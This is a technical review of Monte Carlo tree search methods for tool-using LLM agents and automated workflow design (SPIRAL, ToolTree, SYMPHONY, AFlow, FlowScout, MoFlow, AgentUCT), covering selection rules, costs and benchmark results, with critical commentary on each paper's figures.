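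The same rule spreads errors. Suppose the parcel assistant plans to query the order database, and the Simulator predicts a tracking number. The Planner copies it into a call to the carrier, the Simulator predicts a delivery date, and the Critic rates the plan highly because every step follows from the last. But the shop hasn't shipped the order, so there is no tracking number. A made-up number would do little harm if the agent replaced it with the real one when it ran the plan. The serious mistake is predicting that a number exists, because that steers the search toward the wrong route.

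More iterations don't correct the mistake. The Simulator runs at temperature 0, so its output is nearly deterministic, and the same call in the same state should produce the same wrong prediction each time. The Critic is the same model and may well accept the wrong prediction. MCTS then increasingly favors a plan that works only in the simulated world. Long plans are especially likely to contain such errors. If each prediction is good enough 90% of the time and errors are independent, all six predictions in a six-call plan are good enough only 53% of the time. An agent can limit the damage by running the first call for real, comparing the result with the prediction, and searching again if they differ.

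One of the preprint's examples of success shows how a prediction can end up as an answer. A user asks for the color of a car in an image, and SPIRAL's plan calls an object detector and finishes by stating that the car is red. No tool processed the image during planning, and the Simulator's prompt gives "red sports car" as a sample output. The preprint counts this plan as correct. It mentions a separate prompt for the final success check, so a language model appears to grade the plans. The 83.6% therefore measures how often plans passed this check, which is easier than getting a correct result from real tools.

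### ToolTree: a score before the call and a score after it

*ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted ratings to choose which tool calls to actually run. Before a call runs, a language model rates it from 0 to 1 based on the tool's description and the draft arguments. The same model rates the call again after seeing its output, and the search passes this second rating back up the tree as the reward instead of using a rollout.

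The earlier rating multiplies the exploration bonus in the selection rule:

Q(s, a) + λ · r_pre(s, a) · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

In the first section's example, UCT chose a seldom-tried database query over a web search with a better average score. Suppose the model had rated the web search 0.9 and the database query 0.3 beforehand. With λ = 1 and the same visits and averages, the web search scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.57 = 1.12 and the database query scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.76, so the rule selects the web search.

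ToolTree also uses both ratings to prune the tree. It drops a candidate before running it if the early rating is below a threshold or outside the top few, and it never extends a branch whose later rating is too low. A wrongly low early rating is harder to discover, because it removes a tool before there is any evidence about it. The later rating is based on the call's output, but it can still cut off a call whose output looks useless until a later step uses it.

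In one example, a photo of a road sign gives the distance from London to Paris as 343 km, and the user wants it in miles. The first rollout reads the sign and answers in kilometers, which scores 0.2. The tenth adds a unit conversion and scores 0.9. Its answer, 213.75 miles, is the conversion of 344 km, since 343 km is 213.13 miles. The judge evidently rewarded the right procedure without checking the arithmetic.

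On GTA, a benchmark with 14 tools, GPT-4o's average score was 58.5 with ReAct, 64.8 with LATS and 67.0 with ToolTree. ToolTree also led LATS by an average of two to three points on the m&m benchmark and on ToolBench. All methods had the same compute and rollout budgets. ToolChain*'s A* search scored between best-first search and LATS on both GTA and m&m, whereas Zhuang and colleagues had found that it outperformed MCTS on average.

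Removing parts of ToolTree shows what each one contributes on GTA.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolTree | 76.4 | 18,200 |
| No pruning | 74.6 | 24,100 |
| No rating before the call | 71.8 | 21,100 |
| No rating after the call | 68.9 | 22,900 |
| Neither rating | 66.7 | 24,300 |

Pruning cuts token use by about a quarter without lowering accuracy. Pruning before the call reduces the median number of nodes from about 95 to 70, and pruning after it reduces the median number of rollouts from about 47 to 33. The paper's text attributes these reductions to removing the pruning, evidently by mistake. Rating after the call improves accuracy more than rating before it, which suggests that seeing a real result helps more than predicting one. Yang and colleagues report using GPT-4o here, but the score of 76.4 matches GPT-4o mini's planning score in their main results, so the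 smaller model may have produced these figures.

The version with neither rating is the closest in this table to plain MCTS, and it uses a third more tokens than the full system. ToolTree usually runs faster than LATS, about as fast as Tree of Thoughts, and slower than ReAct and best-first search.

### When every branch is the same

A tree search needs different options to choose from, but sampling one model repeatedly often doesn't produce them. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) measured this in *SYMPHONY* on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. When a single small model proposed four branches, all four were different in under 20% of expansions. Raising the sampling temperature or changing the prompts helped only slightly.

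SYMPHONY makes the branches more diverse by drawing proposals from different models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B together, all four branches were different in over 80% of MBPP expansions, and accuracy rose with diversity on all three benchmarks. SYMPHONY chooses which model to call with a rule much like UCT, applied to models instead of branches. The models also share written notes on failed attempts. Removing the notes lowered accuracy on HotPotQA from 59% to 45%, more than replacing the selection rule did.

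Repeated proposals are sometimes justified. ToolChain* and LATS both treat agreement among samples as a sign that an action is good, and some steps have only one sensible choice. But the search uses the same samples to score actions and to find alternatives, so if they all agree on an action that turns out to be wrong, it has nothing else to try.

SYMPHONY also discounts ratings from uncertain models. It multiplies each rating by 1 minus the entropy of the model's stated confidence. Entropy measures how close that confidence is to an even chance. A confidence of 0.5 reduces the rating to 31% of its value, and a confidence of 0.9 reduces it to 67%. Because entropy is symmetric, a confidence of 0.1 does too, so a rating given with almost no confidence gets the same weight as one given with near certainty.

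### Measured cost per task

The papers measure resource use in different units, so the rows below are not a ranking. In the no-search column, the baseline is ReAct for LATS, ToolTree and SYMPHONY, a single chain-of-thought plan for SPIRAL, and a plain prompted agent for the two web systems.

| Method | Test and model | No search | With search | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% | up to 20 states per search |
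| LATS | HotPotQA, GPT-3.5 | 32% | 63% | 173,290 tokens per solved question |
| WebPilot | WebArena, GPT-4o | 13.1% | 37.2% | up to 10 nodes per subtask |
| SPIRAL | DailyLifeAPIs, Llama 4 Maverick | 58.0% | 83.6% | up to 150 model calls |
| ToolTree | GTA, GPT-4o | 58.5 | 67.0 | 18,200 tokens |
| SYMPHONY | HotPotQA, three large models | 39% | 79% | 9.5 nodes |

SPIRAL makes up to 150 calls, one for each of its three roles in each of 50 iterations. This is fewer than the 240 in the first section's example because SPIRAL has no rollouts. Its charts show that it makes more calls and takes longer than chain-of-thought planning, but uses fewer tokens than sampling three or five chain-of-thought plans. That is surprising for up to 150 calls, since the Planner's prompt alone repeats the full list of tools each time, so most searches probably stop well before the limit.

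SYMPHONY needed far fewer nodes than LATS, which needed 28.4 with the same limit of 10 trajectories, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models. The LATS figure is identical to the one in Zhou and colleagues' paper, where the HotPotQA tests used GPT-3.5, while SYMPHONY used GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, and better models need fewer attempts. With the three small models, SYMPHONY needed 16.4 nodes.

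LATS's token count covers only successful searches. Failed searches run until they reach the search limit, so the average over all questions must be higher. Zhou and colleagues give no token count for ReAct, but it can be roughly estimated from LATS, which expanded about 67 nodes per solved question and used about 2,600 tokens per node. At that rate, a single six-step ReAct attempt would use about 16,000 tokens, so LATS used roughly 11 times as many tokens to answer about twice as many questions.

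## AFlow and FlowScout: Monte Carlo tree search over workflow designs

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, October 2024) designs a reusable workflow template, unlike the planners in the previous section. Each node of its search tree is a candidate workflow, written as a Python program that makes model calls, and each step down the tree edits that program. The root is a single model call with no special instructions.

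AFlow fixes the model, the temperature and the output format, so an edit can change only the prompts and the code that connects the calls. It also supplies ready-made parts called operators. One picks the best of several answers, and another runs generated code against test cases and has the model repair it after a failure. The operators seem to help only a little. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, AFlow reached 93.1% without them and 93.5% with them. In the run without operators, it wrote its own version of the operator that picks the best answer.

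### One round, phase by phase

AFlow uses 20% of a dataset for validation and the rest for the final test. It runs the blank workflow five times on the validation tasks and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most from run to run. It then repeats four phases for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if its three best workflows stay the same for five rounds.

1. Selection: AFlow takes the three best workflows so far plus the initial one, and draws one of these n candidates at random. With s_i as the score of candidate i, the probability of drawing it is

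   P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

The first term gives every candidate the same chance, and the second favors high scores.
2. Expansion: a strong model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) reads the chosen workflow, the record of earlier edits to it and logs of its mistakes, then proposes one change.
3. Evaluation: AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and averages the scores.
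4. Backpropagation: AFlow stores the edit with the parent workflow, marked as a success or a failure, and adds the new score to a common list for later selection.

Zhang and colleagues publish the log of one search on MATH, a set of competition problems. The blank workflow scored 48.7%. Adding an operator that writes and runs Python code raised the score to 52.4%, choosing among several solutions raised it to 52.8%, and adding a detailed step-by-step solution raised it to 55.1% in round 5. None of the later edits in the log scored higher.

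The three best workflows in this log scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percent, the selection rule gives them a 43%, 27% and 22% chance of being selected, and the initial workflow an 8% chance. But the log lists scores as fractions such as 0.551, which make every exponential close to 1 and give each candidate a chance of about 25%. The paper also swaps the values of λ and α between the main text and the appendix, so it is hard to tell how strongly AFlow prefers its better workflows.

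### Differences from textbook MCTS

For comparison, *AgentXRay* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly textbook form of MCTS on a related problem, reconstructing a system's hidden workflow from its inputs and outputs. Its nodes are partial workflows, and the search uses a UCT-style rule, rollouts and backup of rewards.

AFlow does none of these things, and "evolutionary search with a memory" would describe it about as well as "MCTS" does. It has no rollouts because every node is already a complete program. It doesn't walk down the tree or count visits, so a workflow that has already led to five failed edits is as likely to be selected as an untried one with the same score. A new score doesn't change its ancestors' averages, and the parent receives only a note about what the edit did.

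UCT's convergence guarantee therefore doesn't apply to AFlow. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that AFlow can reach any workflow, because code can express all of them and the model has some chance of proposing each valid edit. But the same argument would apply to a program that made random edits, and it gives little indication of what AFlow will find in 20 rounds. Ordinary UCT may also work better. In *Agent-UCT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 91.60% for AFlow and 92.60% for a search with ordinary UCT at the smallest budget in their GSM8K tests.

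The memory is imperfect too, and doesn't always prevent repeated edits. In the MATH log, the model edited the round-2 workflow three times with identical descriptions, each saying to add an operator that generates several solutions and selects the most consistent one. The results were 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%, so the same idea gave scores more than five points apart depending on how the model wrote the code and prompts.

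### Results in 2024

GPT-4o mini executed all the workflows in the main comparison. The baselines included six hand-designed methods, such as taking the majority answer from five samples. They also included ADAS, an earlier automatic search that shows its designer model every previous design. ADAS ran for 30 rounds and AFlow for 20. The scores are percentages on the held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | One model call | Best hand-designed method | ADAS | AFlow |
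|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several passages) | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (math) | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (math) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow averaged 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best single hand-designed method. The "5.7%" improvement in the abstract is the relative gain from this 4.3-point gap. The largest gain, on MBPP, came from a simple program that writes three solutions, picks one, tests it and repairs it if a test fails.

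Some of the gain came from learning how the benchmark grades answers. In the MATH log, the model used the scores to add a prompt instruction that answers should appear in a particular box notation. The best HotpotQA workflow ends with a step that shortens the answer to a bare name or phrase. Such fixes are useful in practice, but they show that the search fits a template to the grader as well as to the tasks.

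### What one search costs

The number of model calls in a design search is roughly

calls = rounds × validation tasks × repeats × calls per workflow

plus one call per round for the model that proposes the edits. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a fifth of it is 33 validation tasks. With AFlow's settings, a search makes 20 × 33 × 5 = 3,300 runs. A coding workflow like the one for MBPP makes four calls if the chosen solution passes its tests at once, which gives 13,200 calls. If every repair fails, it makes eight calls, which gives 26,400. Early rounds run smaller programs, so the real total is probably lower.

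The number of model calls grows with the size of the dataset. Every nonzero score in the MATH log is a multiple of 1/595, which is consistent with 119 validation tasks run five times each. The best MATH workflow makes at least six calls per task, so 20 rounds of six-call workflows would take 20 × 119 × 5 × 6 = 71,400 calls. At least three rounds in the log scored exactly 0, presumably because the new program crashed.

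Running each evaluation five times multiplies the total cost by five. Zhang and colleagues argue that the repeats give more precise feedback and so reduce the number of rounds. But repeats only average out the model's randomness, and GPT-4o mini had little of it at temperature 0. They don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. With 33 validation tasks, solving one more raises the score by three points, however often AFlow runs each task.

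### When reuse repays the search

AFlow reports that running the template on HumanEval's 131 test problems with GPT-4o mini cost $0.0513, or about 0.039 cents per problem. At that price, the 3,300 runs of the search cost roughly $1.29, excluding fees for the model that proposed the edits.

Let S be the cost of the search, c the template's cost per task and a its accuracy, and let c′ and a′ be the cost and accuracy of the alternative. After n tasks, the template has cost (S + nc) / (na) per correct answer, and the alternative costs c′ / a′. The two are equal at

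n = S / (a · c′/a′ − c)

If the bottom of this fraction is zero or negative, the template never catches up.

| Alternative to the template (94.7%, 0.039 cents per task) | Accuracy | Cents per task | Tasks to repay the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one call | 93.9% | 0.486 | about 290 |
| GPT-4o mini, five answers and a vote | 91.6% | 0.137 | about 1,260 |
| GPT-4o mini, one call | 87.0% | 0.017 | never |

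The template can't save money on model fees, but it solves about eight more problems in every hundred than a single call to the same small model, for an extra 2.2 cents. That is a good deal if wrong answers cost even a little.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) did a similar calculation for a search like ADAS in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. The designed agents recovered their design cost after about 15,000 questions on two datasets and never did on the other two. They were compared with hand-made agents that cost less per question, so the savings on each question were small or negative. Whether a design search saves money depends at least as much on the agents it is compared with as on the price of the search.

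*MetaAgent* (2025) finds that designing a new system for every case costs more than designing one for a type of task.

### FlowScout: starting from past executions

Most of AFlow's examples use only model calls and generated code, but an agent that tracks parcels needs real tools. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) adds tool calls to the workflow as separate nodes. It also starts from a workflow mined from past executions instead of AFlow's blank program.

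Each past record contains a user's request, a reference answer and the log of tool calls that solved the task. FlowScout gives the call sequences to PM4Py, a process-mining program, which finds the most common pattern of steps, including branches, parallel steps and repeats. FlowScout then removes the tool names, leaving a skeleton that shows only where tool calls happen. A model call at the start plans the task and another at the end writes the reply. Each tool node selects one of the available tools at run time.

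FlowScout then runs a search that is closer to textbook MCTS than AFlow's. It selects nodes from the root down using a UCT-like score, gives each node at most three children, and adds each new node's reward to all of its ancestors. Like AFlow, it skips the rollout and runs the complete candidate workflow. It tries up to 30 candidates and stops early after five in a row without improvement on a separate validation set.

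Two measures guide the search.

- Tool invocation correctness (TC) compares the workflow's tool calls with the logged ones. It is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer list, and two calls match only if both the tool and its arguments are identical.
- Execution score (ES) rates the final answer. A language model compares it with the reference answer and scores correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity from 0 to 1, and ES is the average.

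Suppose the log for a parcel request has two calls, a database query and a tracking request. A workflow searches the email, makes the same database query, and then sends the wrong tracking number. One of its three calls matches, so its TC is 0.33. ToolChain* divides by the shorter list, so a plan can leave out steps without penalty. FlowScout's version penalizes missing and unnecessary calls, but it also lowers the score of a different sequence that works equally well, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

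The tests used four domains from ToolBench. In the finance domain, which has 341 tools, Hao and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version | TC | ES | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined workflow, no search | 0.460 | 0.212 | 0.01 hours |
| MCTS from an empty workflow | 0.499 | 0.562 | 10.9 hours |
| Mined workflow, then beam search | 0.677 | 0.533 | 38.9 hours |
| Mined workflow, then MCTS | 0.658 | 0.735 | 15.4 hours |

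MCTS raised TC by 43.17% and ES by 246.98% over the mined workflow alone. ES rose so much because the mined workflow hardly worked as a program. Mining also helped, since MCTS scored about a quarter lower on both measures when it started from an empty workflow.

Beam search, which kept the three best candidates at each step, scored 2.81% higher than MCTS on TC and 27.51% lower on ES, and took about 2.5 times as long. Hao and colleagues attribute the lower ES to beam search discarding candidates too early. That is plausible, but the comparison covers one domain, and a single lucky edit can move a score by several points, as in AFlow's log. The time difference is odd because both searches could try 30 candidates. Early stopping may have shortened the MCTS run, and beam search's candidates may have been slower to run.

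FlowScout uses its runs to cover more tasks instead of repeating them. Each finance candidate runs once on 467 optimization requests and 187 validation requests, so 30 candidates take up to 19,620 runs.

Across all four domains, FlowScout averaged 0.752 on TC and 0.738 on ES, compared with 0.390 and 0.627 for a ReAct agent. Its answers also varied less when the researchers repeated the same request. However, it took 22.8 seconds per request, twice as long as ReAct's 11.4. AFlow's workflow scored 0.617 on ES, almost as much as ReAct, although it made no tool calls. The judging model probably gives high scores to answers that merely look complete, since an answer about the weather or a share price shouldn't come that close without live data. The TC results are better evidence that FlowScout handles tools well.

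### Searching for quality and cost together

AFlow optimizes accuracy alone and FlowScout optimizes the average of TC and ES, so neither search favors the cheaper of two workflows with the same score. A designer can subtract a weighted cost from the score, but must choose the weight before the search and repeat the search to change it.

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, September 2026) avoids fixing the weights. Its search measures accuracy, token use, latency, robustness to rewording and consistency across runs. Each node is a partial workflow and stores a set of results instead of one average. The set leaves out any result that another matches or beats on all five measures. The remaining results form the Pareto front, the trade-offs worth choosing between.

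In each round, MoFlow draws random weights for the five measures and builds a workflow one part at a time, preferring parts that did well under similar weights. It runs the finished workflow and records the result up the tree, where it can be used for any weighting. A user can later enter any weights and get a workflow by lookup, without another search or model call. In one search on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, the workflows on the front ranged from a single repair step that used 25,000 tokens to a four-step workflow that used 194,000.

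Lu and colleagues tested MoFlow on six benchmarks with GPT-5 Mini. They scored each method by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs its workflows cover. MoFlow averaged 24.0, ADAS 21.7 and AFlow 20.4. The competing methods ran a new search for each of the 11 weightings, while MoFlow searched once, which gave them an advantage. MoFlow's lead varied by benchmark, and AFlow scored slightly higher on difficult math problems, 21.9 to 21.7.

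One MoFlow search used 116 to 597 million tokens, while a competitor's search for one weighting used 5.6 to 28.7 million. On AIME, a math competition, MoFlow used 132 million tokens, as much as roughly 5 to 24 single-weighting searches. The whole study cost about $14,700 for 12 billion tokens, so at that rate the AIME search cost around $160. MoFlow makes sense for a company whose departments want different trade-offs, but a team that already knows its weights would spend less on a single search with those weights. A variant that predicts scores instead of running the workflows used 2.9 to 3.6 million tokens, but it had first learned from the results of earlier full searches.

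### One agent playing every role

A workflow found by search usually sends each step to the model as a separate request, as if to a different agent. If all the steps use the same model, one agent could run the whole workflow in a single conversation, receiving each role's instructions as the next message. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026) tests this idea. A single conversation could reduce computation because the model can reuse its KV cache, the stored internal state for text it has already processed.

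*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) also introduces OneFlow, a 20-round tree search that subtracts cost from the score and uses a second model to trim each new design. The table gives the average score and total cost with GPT-4o mini over the six benchmarks AFlow used.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | 72.9 | not reported |
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | $6.28 |
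| AFlow, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate calls | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

One agent therefore does about as well as several and costs less. But it follows a workflow that a tree search designed, so this result is not evidence against searching. The larger saving comes from making the search account for cost, which reduced spending by about two-thirds before the agents were merged.

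The savings from merging are also partly estimates. GPT-4o mini runs behind an API, so the researchers calculated its cost as if rereading cached text were free. In their measurements on an open model, Qwen3 8B, merging cut the AFlow workflow's time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds but raised the OneFlow workflow's from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

Merging agents into one can also reduce quality. The argument that one agent can imitate several depends on each step seeing the same text in both cases. Voting among three independent drafts doesn't meet this condition, because in one conversation the second draft follows the first and may copy its mistakes. This may be why AFlow's score on HotpotQA fell from 72.1 to 68.4 when one agent ran the workflow. A single agent also can't mix models, although in a small test a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 79.5, about the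 same as OneFlow with one agent.

FlowScout's comparison with ReAct comes closer to testing whether a plain agent needs a workflow. The workflow gave better answers but took twice as long. Both ran on GPT-4o mini, though, and a stronger model may need less guidance. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026) gives some reason to keep designs simple. It had AI agents build other agents, and the best agents they built for reasoning tasks were plain sampling pipelines, with no tree search and no division into planners and workers.

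### Why a template ages

A template can score lower on new tasks than on the validation set. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and with a few dozen tasks, part of that score is luck. On five of the six benchmarks in MoFlow's tests, hypervolume was 7 to 34% lower on new tasks than in the search. The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same workflows were 63% accurate on the 20 questions used for the search and 83% accurate on 50 others, because the search happened to get harder questions.

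Even a large validation set covers only the kinds of tasks people were sending when it was collected. Suppose template A solves 95% of domestic parcel requests and 50% of international ones, while template B solves 90% and 80%. If 10% of requests are international, A solves 90.5% overall and B solves 89%, so the search returns A. If the international share rises to 30%, A falls to 81.5% and B only to 87%. B is better once the share exceeds about 14%, but the template itself doesn't show when the share has passed that point.

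When Hao and colleagues replaced all the finance tools with others that had similar functions, FlowScout's TC fell from 0.658 to 0.566 and its ES from 0.735 to 0.675. ReAct's ES fell only from 0.611 to 0.605, so FlowScout's lead in ES shrank by almost half. This was a mild test, because every old tool had a close substitute and FlowScout's nodes choose their tools at run time, whereas a template with fixed tool names would have stopped working.

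A workflow found with one model may work less well with another. AFlow found one HumanEval workflow with GPT-4o mini and another with DeepSeek-V2.5. When run on GPT-4o mini, the DeepSeek workflow scored 90.8%, below both the workflow found with GPT-4o mini (94.7%) and a simple vote among five answers (91.6%). Such a drop doesn't always happen, since FlowScout's workflow kept 98% of its ES with two other models.

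Better models also leave less for a template to improve. Compared with a single call, the workflow from GPT-4o mini raised that model's score by 7.7 points but GPT-4o's by only 2.3 points, or three problems out of 131. On GPT-4o it still cost 59% more than a single call. A template that was worth its cost with an older model may not be worth it with a better one.

Checking for this takes far fewer calls than searching again. Running one finished template five times on each of 33 fresh tasks, at four calls per run, takes 660 calls, while a new search takes 13,200. A team can also test the runners-up from the old search and a plain single call on the same tasks, using a few hundred more calls for each, and start a new search only if all of them have fallen behind.

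## AgentUCT: counting the price of each evaluation

AFlow, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses which workflow to edit next without accounting for how much each one costs to test. AgentUCT, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026 and later revised, includes the expected price of the next test in the UCT rule.

### The selection rule with a price

AgentUCT builds a workflow one step at a time. A branch at the root sets the first step, a branch below it sets the second, and a path to the bottom is a complete workflow. At each point, the revised version follows the branch a with the highest value of

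Q(a) + c · √( ln(N + 1) / N(a) ) − β · b(a) / C

The first two terms, the branch's average score and a bonus that shrinks as its number of visits N(a) grows, are almost the same as in ordinary UCT. In the third term, b(a) is the predicted cost of the next complete evaluation through that branch, C is the cost of a typical evaluation, and β sets the weight of cost. Li and colleagues use c = 1.4 and β = 2, so a branch whose predicted cost equals C loses 2 points, a heavy penalty given that scores lie between 0 and 1.

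AgentUCT predicts the cost of an evaluation by sampling 16 ways to complete the workflow, favoring steps that earlier evaluations used. For each sample, it adds up the prices of the steps it hasn't paid for yet, then averages the 16 totals. The initial prices come from a separate calibration run, and the search updates them after each evaluation based on the actual cost.

After an evaluation, AgentUCT passes only the raw quality score up the tree. The price affects where the search goes next but is not included in a branch's average. Including it would be a mistake because a step that costs a lot on the first visit may cost nothing on the second, while a low quality score stays low.

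### A choice that the price reverses

One search log from the experiments shows how the price affects the search. The search had tried eight ways of handling a question, once each, and was choosing where to use its ninth evaluation. One option left the question unchanged, and another added two rewordings of it.

| | Unchanged question | Two rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average score Q | 0.6513 | 0.6160 |
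| Exploration bonus | 2.0752 | 2.0752 |
| Plain UCT value | 2.7265 | 2.6912 |
| Predicted bill, in millions of weighted tokens | 1.776 | 1.016 |
| Price term, with C = 1.471 million | 2.4153 | 1.3812 |
| AgentUCT value | 0.3112 | 1.3100 |

Plain UCT ranks the unchanged question higher by 0.035, while AgentUCT ranks the rewordings higher by almost 1. The price terms differ by 1.03, and two scores can differ by at most 1, so with equal visits AgentUCT would have picked the rewordings even if they had scored 0 and the unchanged question had scored 1.

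The exploration bonus eventually corrects this. If the scores and prices stayed the same, the search would choose the rewordings over this alternative three times before the shrinking bonus reversed the choice, but it made only about ten such choices in total.

The unchanged question has the higher predicted cost even though leaving a question alone costs nothing. Both first steps were already paid for, so the difference comes entirely from the later steps, which AgentUCT had not yet chosen and would pick at random.

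### Steps that are already paid for

For every test question, the system saves its state after each step. A new workflow resumes from the latest saved state reached by the same opening steps and runs only the remaining ones. Li and colleagues call such an opening sequence a prefix.

Suppose that rewriting a question uses 500 tokens, judging the retrieved passages uses 1,500 and writing the answer uses 1,000. The first workflow uses 3,000 tokens per question. A second workflow that changes only the order in which the answering model sees the passages uses 1,000. A third that rewrites the question differently uses the full 3,000, even if its later steps have the same names, because those steps now work on different text.

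The July version of AgentUCT counted only the price of a branch's own next step. In the revision, Li and colleagues prove that this price has no effect on choices between visited branches when every evaluation uses the same full set of questions. One visit to a branch saves that step's results for every question, so the price drops to 0 and the rule becomes plain UCT. The revised rule avoids this by counting the price of every step up to the final answer. The experiments also include an intermediate rule, NextC, which counts only the price of the first step whose results are not yet saved.

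### What the regret bound guarantees

The regret of an evaluation is the gap between the best workflow's score and the score of the workflow the search ran. Li and colleagues prove that AgentUCT's total regret is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of evaluations, plus a constant, so the average regret per evaluation shrinks toward zero. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, but did not verify that their Python program matches the mathematical model.

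The proof assumes a finite tree of workflows, a fixed score for each workflow, evaluations that succeed, and a cache that never deletes a saved step. Each step then costs money only the first time it runs. After enough evaluations every step is cached, every price term is 0, and AgentUCT behaves like ordinary UCT, which has a bound of the same kind.

The proof's guarantee is weak at small budgets because it applies only after the search has run every workflow at least once, and by then the search could simply sort them by score. The main experiment has 61,344 workflows and a budget for about 18 evaluations. The proof's constants are also very large. With eight branches at the root and c = 1.4, its formula requires more than 32,000 choices before it guarantees each branch a second visit, even if every price is 0. The bound also counts evaluations instead of tokens, and it covers scores on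 the questions used in the search, not on new ones.

Li and colleagues construct an example showing that counting prices can help or hurt a short search. The prices stay fixed while the workflows' scores change. With one set of scores, AgentUCT finds a workflow scoring 0.5 while NextC's best scores 0.4, and with the other the results are reversed. When the budget is about two and a half times as large, NextC catches up in the first case, but AgentUCT is still behind in the second.

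### Equal budgets on HotpotQA

The main experiment uses HotpotQA. Each question comes with its own passages, and a workflow has to find the useful ones and write an answer. The workflow can handle the question in eight ways, such as splitting it or having the model write a passage to search with. Combined with the choices of retrieval method, number of passages, reranking and order, these give 61,344 possible workflows. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, writes all the text.

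Every method had a search budget of 32 million weighted tokens, or about 7.4 million ordinary language-model tokens. The weighting counts each token in proportion to the size of the model that processes it. Each evaluation ran a workflow on 150 questions. Li and colleagues then ran the five best workflows on 300 validation questions and the winner on 300 test questions. They ran each method with five random seeds. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

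| Method | Mean test F1 | Standard deviation | Evaluations within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentUCT | 69.57% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| MCTS with random branch choice | 68.80% | 0.87 | 17.8 |
| MCTS with plain UCT | 68.01% | 1.12 | 17.8 |
| AFlow | 67.25% | 1.57 | 21.0 |
| Uniform sampling of complete workflows | 67.18% | 1.59 | 16.8 |

Fifty workflows drawn at random averaged 60.58%. Uniform sampling, which tries about 17 workflows and keeps the best one, gains 6.6 points over that average, and AgentUCT adds another 2.4. All five AgentUCT runs scored at least 69.20%, while the best of the fifty random workflows scored 68.39%, so AgentUCT reliably found good workflows.

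AgentUCT's lead over the other tree searches is less certain. It beat plain UCT with all five seeds, but with one seed both methods returned the same workflow, and their scores differed only because each ran it separately. About 90% of its lead over random branch choice comes from two seeds, and random choice did better with one of the other three. In paired t-tests on the five seeds, AgentUCT's leads over AFlow and uniform sampling are significant at the 5% level, but its leads over plain UCT and random branch choice are not. Li and colleagues had also looked at results on these test questions during development.

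### A tree search that stayed at the root

The four original MCTS methods (AgentUCT, NextC, plain UCT and random choice) start by evaluating one workflow for each of the eight ways to handle a question. These eight evaluations used 12.3 to 16.6 million of the 32 million weighted tokens, leaving enough for about ten more. The 20 searches made 214 adaptive choices in total, all at the root.

The searches had little chance to go deeper. MCTS compares the options below a branch only after trying each of them once, and seven of the eight branches lead to 30 retrieval methods each. A search would need at least 30 evaluations in one of those branches before making its first informed choice there, but the whole budget allowed about 18. Trying every second-level option once would take 213 evaluations, 12 times the budget. The searches chose the first step of each workflow and filled in the rest at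 random.

Scores had little influence even at the root. In plain UCT, a branch's second visit lowers its bonus by about 0.6, while the scores of the fifty random workflows differed by 0.2 at most. Plain UCT therefore visits every branch twice before it visits any branch a third time. With eight branches and about ten choices, the scores decide only the order of the visits and which branches get the one or two extra visits. Plain UCT probably lost to random branch choice by chance.

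Saved prefixes didn't help much either. Each adaptive evaluation used a new retrieval method after an already saved first step, so it could usually reuse only one step out of nine. AgentUCT and plain UCT both restored 6.8% of steps from the cache.

In 28 of 48 cases, the price term reversed the choice that plain UCT would have made at the same point. It did not increase the number of evaluations, so any real gain must come from which workflows AgentUCT tried.

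The choice of first step seems unlikely to explain that gain, because AgentUCT's five runs returned workflows with five different first steps and test scores within 0.8 points of each other. The number of retrieved passages looks more important. The four methods selected 20 distinct workflows across three budgets, and all 20 retrieved ten passages, the maximum, which a random workflow does a quarter of the time. The number of passages is set in the fourth step of a workflow, which the search tree never reached. Only a controlled test could show that the number of passages caused the better scores, but comparing the four settings would have taken just a few evaluations.

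When each evaluation uses this much of the budget, a search tree adds little unless it has few options at each level. Designers can remove weak options in advance or put the most influential decisions near the root. They can also make each evaluation use less of the budget, for example by asking fewer questions, but halving the 150 questions would still allow only about 36 evaluations.

### How much the price forecast matters

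Li and colleagues tested simpler forecasts with the same five seeds and the same budget.

| Forecast | Mean test F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentUCT | 69.57% | 0.28 |
| Step prices fixed at their starting values | 69.10% | 0.79 |
| Later steps sampled uniformly | 68.40% | 1.80 |
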